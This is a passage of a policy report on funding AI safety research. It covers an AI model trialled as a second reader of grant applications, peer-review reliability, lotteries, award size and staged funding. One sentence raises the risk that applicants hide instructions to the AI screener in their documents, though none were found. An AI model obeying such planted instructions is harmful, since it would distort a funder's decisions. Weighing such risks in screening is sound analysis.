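The model gave the same rating as the manager in 73% of cases. He had initially rejected about 75% of applications, so a rule that rejected everyone would have agreed with him slightly more often. The model never dismissed an application he thought very promising or gave its highest rating to one he had dismissed.

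The disagreements were more useful. In about a fifth of cases, the manager and the model disagreed about whether the applicant was promising. After reading the model's explanation and reconsidering, the manager adopted its rating for 13% of all applications. He lowered his rating for 9% and raised it for 4%, which gave about four applicants a second chance.

The checking took around 13 hours, or eight minutes per application, though the manager was doing something else for much of that time. This was in addition to his own reading. If AISI replaced the second reader with a model for 800 expressions of interest, and a person spent eight minutes on each result, the second reading would take about 110 hours instead of 400.

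The trial had only one assessor, and it can't show whether the model chose good research, because the projects have hardly begun. The comparison also wasn't fully independent, because the model could sometimes see the manager's email replies to applicants, and he improved its instructions during the trial. The model tended to favour claims it could easily check, such as the number of tests a team's software passed. The manager was worried about people who only pretended to understand the subject, and the model was worse at spotting them.

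A public funder would also have to keep unpublished ideas confidential and explain its rejections. Applicants might hide instructions to the model in their documents, although the manager found no sign of this. The safest use would be to let a model send a rejected application back for another human reading, but never reject one by itself. Its mistakes would then waste some of the funder's time without depriving anyone of a grant.

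Applicants are using AI too, which makes proposals less informative. The manager received applications that AI had obviously written. Many resembled one another, and they were often full of impressive numbers but short of ideas. He counts such writing against applicants because it may indicate low motivation or weak skills, and he suspects that some people just told an AI agent to find money. He regrets that marking these applications down penalises talented outsiders and people who aren't fluent in English.

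AI may not save applicants much effort. In the contest model, if everyone can write a proposal of a given strength in half the time, they all write stronger proposals and spend as much time as before. The greater danger is that AI makes a poor idea as easy to write up as a good one. Competitions work only because poor ideas are normally harder to write up well, so a funder would learn much less from each proposal. The funder might also have more to read. If AI doubled the number of expressions of interest to 1,600, reading each one twice, for half an hour each time, would take 43 people a week.

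Funders can respond by relying less on written proposals. The manager held video calls with a few finalists he was unsure about, and the small Australian scheme interviewed eight to eleven teams in each round. If three assessors had interviewed each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted teams for half an hour, that would have taken them about 150 hours in total, a tenth of the middle estimate for reviewing the full applications.

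## Whether reviewers can pick out the best proposals

Choosing projects carefully takes applicants and reviewers a lot of time, which is worth spending only if it leads to better research. A funder should be willing to pay for weeks of reviewers' work if they can tell which of 100 sound proposals will achieve most. If they can only tell sound proposals from hopeless ones, the funder could check each proposal quickly and then draw lots among the sound ones.

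Researchers have studied whether reviewers who read the same proposal give it similar scores, and whether those scores predict how well the research turns out. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, for example because the same famous name impresses them all. But if a score depends mostly on who read the proposal, it can't predict much. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from medicine and other established sciences.

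### How far reviewers agree

In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published an experiment that copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They gave 25 grant applications to 43 reviewers and found no agreement about the applications' quality, in either the scores or the written comments. The NIH had eventually funded the research in all 25, so the experiment shows that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals but doesn't show whether they can recognise bad ones.

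A much larger study reached a less extreme result. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, whose reviewers score proposals from 1 to 7. They calculated the reliability of a review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. For a single review it was only 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews helps because some of the errors cancel out:

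reliability of the average = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one review and k is the number of reviewers. At the Research Council of Norway, r was 0.23, so the combined reliability is 0.47 with three reviewers and 0.77 with 11. Researchers commonly treat 0.75 as the minimum for "good" reliability. To reach it, the four funders would need between eight and 14 reviewers per proposal, but they use three to five on average. If AISI's reviewers were as consistent as the Research Council's, the Alignment Project would need 11 reviewers for each of its 101 full applications. At five hours per review, that would take over 5,500 hours.

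Differences in reviewers' strictness cause little of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that correcting every score for the reviewer's usual strictness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Reviewers who spent more time on a proposal disagreed slightly less. Specialists disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement, perhaps because they know more about what could go wrong. A funder that replaces generalists with specialists may get better advice but is unlikely to get more agreement.

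Some studies are more favourable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found high agreement among the three experts who usually assessed each proposal for these EU research grants. This needn't contradict the Norwegian result, because there are different ways to measure agreement. The Norwegian reviewers' scores were also close together, about 0.6 points from the proposal's average. That is close enough to tell a 3 from a 6, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a 5.2 and a 5.4, and funders usually have to make many choices that close.

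In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding in 81% to 82% of cases for the poorer proposals, but only 33% to 35% for the best. Part of this gap is due to the strict funding threshold, because two reviewers who each reject most proposals will often agree on a rejection by chance.

Meetings don't reliably solve the problem. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, summarises a study in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' original scores. In another study, discussion brought the scores within each panel closer together but moved the panels' scores further apart.

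Disagreement on this scale changes who gets funded. Researchers in Australia simulated what would have happened to 2,705 applications if different reviewers had scored them. Of the 620 that had won funding, about 250 won in every simulation, and the other 59% sometimes lost.

### Whether scores predict results

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels give each application a percentile score, and lower is better. Grants that scored ten points worse produced about 19% fewer citations. Reviewers could get this result just by favouring successful scientists, so Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publications, experience, earlier grants and institutions. Among these applicants, a score ten points worse was still associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers had apparently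 noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

Li and Agha found that scores were most informative among the applications that reviewers liked best, and that the panels showed no ability to avoid projects that led to little-cited papers. This doesn't fit the idea that reviewers can only remove weak proposals. Officials sometimes overruled the panels, as ARPA-E's directors often do, and did well when they did. The 1% of grants that they funded despite very poor scores did better than expected from those scores.

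*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) re-analysed the same data and reached a more negative conclusion. It covered only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because funders now have to choose mainly among applications of this quality. A ten-point better score was still associated with about 96 more citations on average, but scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity.

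The two analyses differ mostly in what they count as useful. Citations had a standard deviation of 574 in Li and Agha's sample, so a difference of 96 is small compared with the luck in any one project. An average gain of that size is still valuable to the NIH, which awards thousands of grants. But a funder choosing between two good proposals learns very little from their scores, and one with only 60 projects might never notice the benefit.

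Other studies at the NIH found an even weaker link between review scores and results. Wang cites a study of 6,873 grants for heart, lung and blood research. Given two grants, only one of which led to a very highly cited paper, the panel had scored that one better 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

These studies cover only funded projects, so they can't show how well reviewers reject bad proposals. Reviewers could be good at that even if their judgments only weakly predict results among funded projects. The 2009 US economic stimulus partly solved this problem by letting the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 projects that would normally have missed the funding cutoff. They earned about as many citations per dollar as 458 projects that had met it. This doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good, but it suggests that reviewers can't distinguish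 well between proposals on either side of the cutoff.

Wang's own study avoids the problem and is also closer to AI safety. It covers 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. Researchers usually try to publish rejected papers elsewhere, so Wang could compare how often the papers were later cited. Wang asked what would have happened if the conference had accepted 10% more papers. The rejected papers with the highest average scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers chosen at random. With only 1% more papers, the advantage was 10.7 points.

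Wang also tested a rule that resembles a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer save a proposal that the others would reject. Supporters of golden tickets think panels prefer inoffensive ideas and pass over the most original ones. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used them since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. In Wang's test, papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers chosen at random, and clearly worse than those with the best average scores. This result may not apply to real golden tickets, because a reviewer who can use a ticket only once may choose more carefully, and the study measured average citations, not the rare breakthroughs that golden tickets are meant to find.

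The conference results are good evidence that scores from machine-learning reviewers contain some information. However, Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan. The random draw also included the worst of the rejected papers. A funder would normally remove weak proposals before drawing lots, which would probably reduce the advantage of following the scores.

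### How a partial lottery works

A partial lottery uses reviewers' scores where they are informative and chance where they aren't. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 20:

1. Reviewers check each proposal against a minimum standard, and 55 fail.
2. The funder estimates how much each remaining score might change with different reviewers. Eight proposals would win with almost any set of reviewers, so it funds them.
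3. It draws 12 of the other 37 at random, which gives each about a one-in-three chance.

Many funders leave out the second step. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), most funders that use lotteries, including the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council, draw from all the proposals that pass. In the example, each of the 45 would have a 44% chance of funding, and on average four or five of the eight clear winners would get nothing. The paper's objection is that such a draw can fund a weak proposal and reject a clearly better one.

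The second step needs a statistical model, which is harder to explain to applicants. Researchers who re-analysed Swiss National Science Foundation scores recommended this approach because the ranking near the funding line was too uncertain to justify a sharp cut-off. They also published individual votes from part of one call. Of 239 unfunded proposals, 53 had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. The data don't include later results, so they can't show whether any of the 53 deserved funding.

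### What the British Academy's trial has found

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for its small research grants since 2022. The grants are worth up to £10,000 over two years. Under the *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*, assessors decide whether each proposal is good enough to fund, based on its quality, the applicant's record, the methods, the timetable and the costs. Every proposal that passes goes into the draw. The Academy tells unsuccessful applicants either that they lost the draw or which criteria they failed.

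The clearest effect of partial randomisation has been on who applies. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), one of whom works for the Academy, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. They estimate that the lottery attracted about 500 more people a year, with a particularly large increase among Asian and British Asian researchers.

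The share of awards going to non-white researchers also rose, from 19% to 34%, while their share of applications rose from 25% to 35%, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). Most of this increase in awards probably came from the new applicants, not the draw. Campus Morning Mail's *Brits trial lucky dip for research funding* reported that an analysis of earlier rounds, done before the trial, found that random selection would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or region.

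Whether the lottery saves work is less clear. The Academy wanted to reduce the burden on assessors, but they now have almost twice as many proposals to read. If passing or failing a proposal takes half as long as ranking it, their total work is about the same as before. Applicants may spend less time polishing their proposals, as the contest model predicts, but if the number of grants stays the same, each applicant has a much smaller chance of winning. The Academy now makes unsuccessful applicants miss a round before they resubmit a proposal, which should limit the number of submissions.

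A funder could save more by holding the draw first and reviewing only the proposals drawn. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a German study that associated this order with a lower estimated cost and a higher proportion of women. But the draw will eliminate some of the best proposals before anyone reads them.

Nobody yet knows whether the Academy's lottery has led to better or worse research. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because three years were too short to see the results of two-year grants.

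### Why AI safety may be different

No AI safety funder appears to have published a comparison of its reviewers' scores with what the projects later achieved. The Corrigibility Research Fund's trial measured how often a person and an AI model agreed, but not whether either was right. The Alignment Project's winners have had less than a year to produce results.

Evidence from medicine may not transfer well to AI safety, because the field has no accepted measure of success. Citations are a poor guide to whether research has reduced the risk from AI. A paper on a training technique that makes chatbots more helpful could be cited thousands of times and do nothing for safety, so a reviewer who predicts citations perfectly might still choose the wrong projects.

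Researchers also disagree about which problems matter. Suppose one reviewer thinks that only mathematical proofs can make advanced AI safe, and another thinks such proofs will never apply to real models. They might give a proposal for work on these proofs a 7 and a 1, which average to 4, the same as a proposal both consider mediocre. Adding reviewers would make the average more stable, but the average would mainly reflect how many reviewers held each view. A funder could ask reviewers to score the importance of the problem and the quality of the plan separately, and then decide for itself which problems to support.

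Rapid change makes prediction harder still, because a reviewer has to judge both whether the team can do the work and whether anyone will need the result when it is ready. Even Dalrymple, a specialist running a £59 million programme, underestimated how fast AI models would improve.

Screening is still useful. Open calls in AI safety attract established researchers, complete beginners and people who have relabelled other work, so even rough judgements can remove many bad proposals. Irving's comment that about 100 of the Alignment Project's 800 applications were very promising suggests that AISI's reviewers thought quality varied widely. The value of the second stage is more doubtful, because reviewers then had to choose among proposals that specialists already liked.

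### A test that a funder could run

An AI safety funder could measure its reviewers' skill during an ordinary call. Suppose it has 100 shortlisted proposals and money for 60, about the same as the Alignment Project:

1. Four reviewers score each proposal separately, before any discussion. They also estimate the chance of a result that someone can check later, such as another organisation using the method within two years. The funder stores the scores and doesn't show them to anyone who will judge the results.
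2. It funds the 40 proposals with the best scores, rejects the bottom 20, and draws 20 winners from the 40 in the middle.
3. It keeps in touch with all 100 teams, and pays the unsuccessful ones a small fee to report what they did instead.
4. Two years later, new judges assess the results without knowing the scores or which projects won by lot. They check whether the findings held up when others repeated the work, and whether a developer or government has used them.

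If the scores are informative, the projects that reviewers liked best should do better than those in the middle. Because chance decided which of the middle 40 won the draw, any large difference between winners and losers is probably due to the grant. By comparing them, the funder would also learn how much of the research would have happened without its money, which applicants' own claims can't reliably show.

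The draw would replace, on average, only about ten of the 60 projects that the scores alone would have chosen. The funder would suffer a one-time loss of quality only if reviewers can rank the middle group, and it would then know to follow their ranking in future. Applicants might complain, but Wang cites a survey of applicants to a New Zealand scheme that uses a lottery, in which supporters of random selection outnumbered opponents by about two to one.

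One call would be too small to show whether scores predict results. With 60 funded projects, the funder could expect to detect a correlation of about 0.35 or more, where 0 means the scores are useless and 1 means they are perfect. If the true correlation were about 0.09, as in the re-analysis of NIH grants, the funder would need around 1,000 projects to detect it, so several funders would have to ask the same questions and combine their data. The judges would also disagree with each other, so each project would need several. In such a small field, some judges would recognise whose work they were reading.

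The British Academy is already doing part of this. Researchers at the University of Oxford and City St George's, University of London, will track the past and future publications of applicants who consent. This tracking should show what the grants achieve, but it may not show whether reviewers can identify the very best proposals, because the Academy asks its assessors only whether a proposal is good enough.

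AISI could start without waiting for another call for proposals. If it kept its reviewers' scores from the Alignment Project's first round, it could seal them now and have outsiders judge the 60 projects when they finish. It could also ask the 41 teams rejected at the final stage whether they found other money, did the work anyway or dropped the project.

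## Many small awards or a few large ones

A funder that has chosen good proposals must still decide how much to give each one. With £10 million, a government could make 50 awards of £200,000, the most that AISI's Challenge Fund gives one project. It could instead make ten awards of £1 million, the usual maximum in the Alignment Project, or give the whole sum to one institute.

### The case for breadth

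A funder that makes 50 awards can try 50 ideas, which is attractive in AI safety because nobody knows which approaches will work. James Evans of the University of Chicago, who studies research teams, recommends funding "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts", according to UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*. He compares this to venture capital, where most investments fail and a few succeed on a large scale.

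A bad choice also costs less when awards are small. If one team achieves nothing, the government loses 2% of the fund with 50 equal awards and 10% with ten. This matters more when reviewers can't tell which sound proposals are best.

Small awards let more people lead a project, and experienced leaders are scarce in AI safety. In a large group, most researchers work on the leader's ideas. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019), a review of the debate, cites a 1985 warning that the heads of big teams become "science managers" who spend nearly all their time on applications and administration. John Walsh, who studies innovation, told The Conversation that people in small teams may also take more risks because less money and fewer careers are at stake.

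### The case for depth

At £150,000 per person per year, the figure used earlier, an award of £200,000 pays for one researcher for 16 months. An award of £1 million pays for three researchers and an engineer for 20 months. The engineer can write software that all three use, and if one person leaves, the others can carry on.

Some experiments need a minimum size to give a reliable result. Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI model helps beginners with a laboratory task, and that 50% of beginners would succeed without the model and 60% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the team needs about 390 people in each group. At £500 a person, the experiment costs £390,000. With £200,000, the team could afford only 200 people in each group and would miss the difference about half the time. Two teams with £200,000 each could combine their results, but only if they had planned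 the same experiment.

University research has minimum sizes too. *Mean field game model of the impact of reductions in support*, a study of US universities, classes engineering professors with less than $100,000 a year of outside money as inactive in research, because they can't sustain a viable programme. That threshold is a convention and wasn't measured. Average spending per engineering professor at the 146 universities the study covers was $502,000.

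Aagaard and colleagues found few outright defenders of concentrating funding. The clearest were Hicks and Katz, who argued in 2011 that policymakers dislike inequality and therefore spread money more evenly than scientists' results justify. In their view, if a few people produce most of the important work, they should get most of the money. But a study of Japanese university researchers published the same year found that funding was already more unequal than publications. Funders would also have to know in advance who the productive people are, which is difficult in a field where many have short records.

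### A simple model of award size

The model below shows how start-up costs favour large awards and falling returns favour small ones. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not the result of a study. Suppose a project that receives x pounds produces

output = (x − c)^a

Here c is the cost of getting started, such as recruiting people and adapting software. A project that gets less than c produces nothing. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly returns fall. If a project has four times as much money left after start-up, its output doubles when a is 0.5 and roughly triples when a is 0.8.

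A funder with a budget of B can make B ÷ x awards, so

total output = (B ÷ x) × (x − c)^a

Larger awards make each project more productive but leave money for fewer projects. The total is highest at the point where a 1% larger award raises a project's output by exactly 1%, which just makes up for having 1% fewer projects. That happens at

best award = c ÷ (1 − a)

If the start-up cost c is £100,000, about eight months of one researcher's time, the best award is £200,000 when a is 0.5 and £500,000 when a is 0.8. At 0.5, extra money soon loses its value, so the funder does best with small projects, even though each spends half its award on getting started. At 0.8, extra money stays useful for longer, so the best award is larger and start-up takes only a fifth of it.

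The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so a funder whose budget doubles should make twice as many awards of the same size. In this model, giving somewhat too much is also safer than giving barely enough. When a is 0.5, awards of £300,000 produce 94% as much in total as awards of £200,000. Awards of £110,000 produce only 57% as much, because the teams spend nearly everything on getting started.

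If assessing and following each award costs k from the same budget, the funder can make only B ÷ (x + k) awards, and the best size becomes

best award = (c + a × k) ÷ (1 − a)

The earlier middle estimate for the Alignment Project implies that experts' time costs about £10,000 per award. With that value of k, the best award rises from £200,000 to £210,000 when a is 0.5, and from £500,000 to £540,000 when a is 0.8. If the government also counts applicants' time, at £45,000 per award, the best awards rise to £255,000 and £720,000. Assessment costs are therefore a reason for somewhat larger awards, but they matter less than c and a unless the awards are very small.

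The model assumes that all proposals are equally good. In practice the 50th-best proposal is usually weaker than the tenth-best, which favours fewer, larger awards. The model also counts the total output of all projects, but a funder hoping for one breakthrough cares mostly about the best result and may prefer to fund more projects. It leaves out the value of training people and any overlap between projects.

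The model's most important simplification is to treat c as the same for everyone. A university team that already has staff and software may need almost nothing to start, while a new charity may need far more than £100,000. If c is zero, only the cost of assessment keeps the best award size above zero.

### What studies of grant size have found

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian university researchers who won grants in 2002 from the country's natural sciences funder. They assumed that a researcher's impact is proportional to her funding raised to a power, b. If b is below 1, doubling a grant less than doubles the impact, and two small grants should achieve more than one large one. If b is above 1, large grants are better. They estimated b for four measures of impact:

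| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the most-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

In animal biology, researchers with grants twice as large published 32% more papers and received 69% more citations. Funding explained only 3% to 28% of the differences in impact between researchers. Researchers whose grants grew in the following four years did not, on average, publish more as a result.

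Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher on twice the average grant with two on average grants. The better-funded researcher's most-cited paper earned 14% fewer citations than the pair's most-cited paper, and the pair produced 20% more papers that were highly cited. Two researchers do better than one with extra money because luck and talent vary so much between researchers.

These results support many small grants less firmly than Fortin and Currie conclude. Five of the 12 estimates are statistically indistinguishable from 1, the value at which grant size makes no difference to impact per dollar. There were also signs of a minimum useful grant, somewhere between C$16,000 and C$25,000 a year. When Fortin and Currie left out researchers below that level, the estimate for papers rose from 0.40 to 0.98 in animal biology and from 0.84 to 1.12 in chemistry. Above the minimum, the number of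 papers grew roughly in proportion to funding.

The grants paid for students, supplies and fieldwork, while universities paid the professors. Much of the model's c was therefore already covered. An AI safety non-profit that has to pay its lead researcher from the grant can't assume that C$25,000 a year is enough to start.

Aagaard and colleagues screened 3,567 articles and examined 92, including 19 studies that related grant size to results. In 17 of the 19, larger grants had no visible benefit, produced worse results, or brought diminishing returns above some threshold. The other two found benefits but did not check whether these shrank as grants grew.

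The funding level at which returns diminish varies widely. At one US medical institute, a laboratory's output rose only modestly once its funding passed about $300,000 a year and fell above about $750,000. At another, diminishing returns began only when a whole grant exceeded about $4.5 million. Aagaard and his co-authors conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. Almost half of the 92 articles cover medicine, and over half concern the US or Canada.

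Diminishing returns alone do not show that grants are too big. In the model, each extra pound above c adds less than the one before, yet the best award is two to five times c. To decide whether to cut grants, a funder has to compare average output per pound at different grant sizes, including the cost of starting more projects.

Newer studies come closer to that comparison. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, analysed 182,810 grants in life science and medicine. They counted how often the grant-holders' papers covered emerging subjects, which they identified by the index terms whose use was growing fastest each year. Researchers with larger grants covered more of these subjects, but those with grants under 5 million yen (roughly £25,000) covered the most per yen. Many of the small grants went to people without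 outstanding records.

This is good evidence for small grants to people who already have a salary, since the Japanese scheme doesn't pay lead researchers. But Ohniwa and colleagues counted only papers by the lead researcher. They acknowledge that this biases the comparison against large grants, which may support several groups whose other papers were left out.

The best grant size also depends on the subject. Duan (2022), in *How large of a grant size is appropriate?*, studied projects that began in 2011, when China's main science funder sharply increased its average grant. He concluded that physics needed neither larger grants nor larger teams, geography needed larger grants, and management research needed more people instead of more money. The largest physics grant was only 1.7 times the smallest, so the study provides little evidence about much bigger awards.

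AI safety research probably varies at least as much. A mathematician working on a proof needs time and perhaps one colleague, while a study with 780 participants needs a large sum at once. A funder that sets one award size for both will waste money on one of them.

### Whether small teams have better ideas

Evans based his advice on Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a 2019 analysis of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They used an index that asks whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. Later papers that cite it without citing any of its references count in its favour, and later papers that cite both count against it:

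disruption = (papers citing only it − papers citing it and its references) ÷ (both groups + papers citing only its references)

The disruption index runs from −1 to 1. An earlier draft, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that single authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the 5% most-cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. Teams of ten were more likely to write highly cited papers, which mostly developed existing ideas. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and his co-authors compared papers the same person wrote in teams of different sizes and accounted for the papers' subjects.

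The draft gives two reasons for caution about applying its finding, that small teams produce more disruptive work, to AI safety grants. First, the pattern did not hold in engineering and computing, perhaps because the data covered journals but not the conference papers in which computer scientists publish much of their best work. Second, among papers that acknowledged money from major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers, or applicants who expected caution, may have removed the small teams' advantage. A government that makes 50 small awards through an ordinary panel may therefore not get the unconventional work it hoped for.

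In October 2026, Huang and Xie challenged the main finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026). They point out that larger teams cite more references, and that a longer reference list automatically lowers the index. Suppose a later paper has a 5% chance of also citing any given reference in the original paper. If the original has five references, 23% of later papers will cite at least one of them. If it has 30, 79% will, and the original will look much less disruptive even if its ideas are just as new.

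Huang and Xie corrected for this by comparing a paper with one of its references at a time and averaging the results. Across 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They also tested both measures on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including papers that won Nobel Prizes. A breakthrough paper scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper 94% to 98% of the time on the new measure, compared with 26% to 79% on the old one.

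The criticism of the old index is convincing, but the new measure doesn't settle the question. A paper scores well if it gets many more citations than the typical work it cites, so the measure may partly reward popularity, and recognised breakthroughs are usually popular. Huang and Xie also warn that the pattern doesn't show that adding people makes a paper more original. Large teams may have more money or choose different subjects.

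Both studies count a paper's authors, which doesn't show how large a grant was. A £1 million award can pay for four papers by three people each, and a paper with ten authors can draw on five small grants. The new analysis leaves funders little reason to prefer small awards on the grounds that small teams are more original. The argument that more awards mean more attempts doesn't depend on either measure.

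### Cash awards of three sizes

The table shows the model's results for the £10 million budget, with c at £100,000. Total output from 50 awards is set at 100, and the figures for the other two choices are relative to that.

| | 50 awards of £200,000 | Ten awards of £1 million | One institute with £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for each recipient | One researcher for 16 months | Four people for 20 months | 13 people for five years |
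| Share of the budget at risk if one recipient fails | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Total output if a is 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Total output if a is 0.8 | 100 | 116 | 79 |

If returns fall quickly, 50 awards of £200,000 do much better than ten of £1 million. If they fall slowly, the ten larger awards do slightly better, though a funder might still prefer 50 for the sake of variety. But if the work costs £400,000 to start, as the study of beginners in a laboratory might, the 50 smaller awards produce nothing.

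The figures for the institute are too pessimistic because the model treats it as a single project. A real institute would divide the money among teams that share engineers, software and administration. If a is 0.5 and sharing halves the start-up cost to £50,000, the institute could run 100 projects of £100,000 each and produce 41% more than the 50 separate awards. But one group of managers would choose all 100 projects, so a mistaken belief among them can affect every project.

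The size of a cash award should depend on what the recipient already has. A professor with a salary and two PhD students may do a lot with £100,000, whereas a new organisation may need £1 million before it produces anything. The Alignment Project's range of £50,000 to £1 million allowed for this difference. The lower end suits only existing teams, since £50,000 pays for one researcher for four months.

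### Computing time at the same three sizes

Computing time is different, because getting a project started takes mostly people's work and little processing. The start-up requirement c is therefore low when measured in GPU-hours. This favours small awards, provided that someone else pays the people who do that work.

Returns also fall in steps. Suppose a team trains a series of models to see whether a danger grows with size, starting at 1 billion parameters and doubling each time. By the rule used earlier, each model takes four times as much computing as the one before. At £2 per GPU-hour, awards of the same three values would allow:

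| Computing time per team | Number of teams | Models in the series | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GPU-hours (£200,000) | 50 | 5 | 16 billion parameters |
| 500,000 GPU-hours (£1 million) | 10 | 7 | 64 billion parameters |
| 5 million GPU-hours (£10 million) | 1 | 8 | 128 billion parameters |

Fifty teams could each study a different danger in five sizes of model. One institute could study one danger in eight sizes and have about 3 million GPU-hours left for repeats or other questions. The small awards would produce far more results, but all 50 teams would miss a danger that appears only in models with more than 30 billion parameters, which the ten teams with larger awards would detect.

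This suggests using small awards to find effects and a few large ones to check whether the most worrying effects persist in bigger models. The large awards needn't go to institutes. A university team with two good programmers can use 500,000 GPU-hours, although it may need a cash grant to keep the programmers.

Small awards of computing time also need cheap assessment. Suppose a project uses £4,000 of computing to get its software working, and a is 0.5. If review costs nothing, the best award is worth £8,000, or 4,000 GPU-hours. If expert review costs the government £10,000 per award, the best size rises to £18,000. A quick check by an official, as in the AIRR's Gateway route, therefore helps make small awards worthwhile.

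### Starting small and then choosing

A funder can make many small awards and then give larger ones to the projects that do best. With £8 million, for example, it could pay 20 teams £200,000 each, look at their results after a year, and give four of them £1 million each. Venture capitalists invest in much the same way. The AIRR used a similar approach for computing time, and some of the money in Resolution's grant is held back until the organisation has grown.

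The benefit depends on how well the funder chooses at the second stage, because the first stage uses half the money. Suppose four of the 20 approaches would work at full scale. If the funder had skipped the first stage and made eight £1 million awards, choosing no better than chance, it would have backed 1.6 of those four on average.

Suppose the second-stage assessors recognise three of the four good projects but also mistake four of the other 16 for good ones. They can't tell these seven apart, so they choose four at random. On average 1.7 of the winners will be good, barely more than without the first stage. If the assessors recognise all four good projects and mistake only one other for a good one, the average rises to 3.2, twice as many as without the first stage. The small projects may also produce useful results and train their leaders, which this comparison leaves out.

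Assessors at the second stage therefore have to judge evidence rather than plans. They should read the code, repeat an important experiment and consider whether the result would still hold in a larger model. If three specialists each spend 20 hours on each of 20 projects, the 1,200 hours would cost about £110,000, less than 3% of the second-stage money. That cost is reasonable, but the work requires people who could do the research themselves. The officials who followed the projects may also be too attached to them to choose fairly.

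Early success can also be due to luck. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of applicants on either side of a funding line. Those who narrowly won later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers stopped applying. Staged funding could have the same effect if only first-stage winners can apply for the larger awards. Keeping one or two of those awards open to teams without a first-stage award would give a good team another chance.

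First-stage teams will also choose experiments that look impressive within a year. A team that shows a popular safeguard doesn't work has produced a valuable result, but it may have nothing to expand. Assessors need to judge separately whether the first project was good and whether more money would achieve more.

The decision is also hard to time. If the funder waits for the final reports and then takes four months to decide, a charity with three researchers needs £150,000 to keep them in the meantime. If the funder decides in the eighth month, a team that spent three months recruiting has only five months of results.

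### AISI's follow-on awards

AISI planned to use this method in its first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, with about 20 exploratory awards followed by larger bids. When it announced the 20 winners, AISI called their awards "seed grants" but did not mention a second stage in its plans for the next 12 months.

It is unclear whether AISI ever made the larger awards. At the end of May 2026, its grants page listed no second phase and still described the 20 projects as under way. But the page was out of date, since it still advertised a June 2025 webinar for applicants. AISI may also have supported some of the teams through its later schemes without calling this a follow-on.

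If Granted AI is right that the total was £8.5 million, at least £4.5 million would have remained after the first awards, enough for four £1 million grants. A team deciding whether to keep its staff after the first year would have needed to know whether that money was still available and when it could apply. A funder can prevent this uncertainty by setting aside the second-stage budget before opening the first call, and publishing the amount and the deadline.

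## Whether conditions and co-funders change what is studied

Funders usually restrict awards of any size to a particular subject. A government that reserves £3 million for AI safety will get £3 million worth of projects described as AI safety, but it may get much less than £3 million worth of new safety research.

Some of the money may fund work that a team was already doing under another name. It may also draw people out of other fields. Their safety research is new, but if their previous work was just as useful, society gains nothing from the move.

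### Additionality in numbers

Additionality is the research that happens only because of the funding. Suppose the £3 million pays 20 researchers for a year, at £150,000 each, and the funder could somehow learn what they would have done without it:

| Without the call, they would have done | Researchers | New safety research | Loss to other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same safety research, with another funder's money | 6 | None | None |
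| The same work, without calling it AI safety | 4 | None | None |
| Research on another subject | 7 | 7 years | 7 years |
| A job outside research | 3 | 3 years | None |

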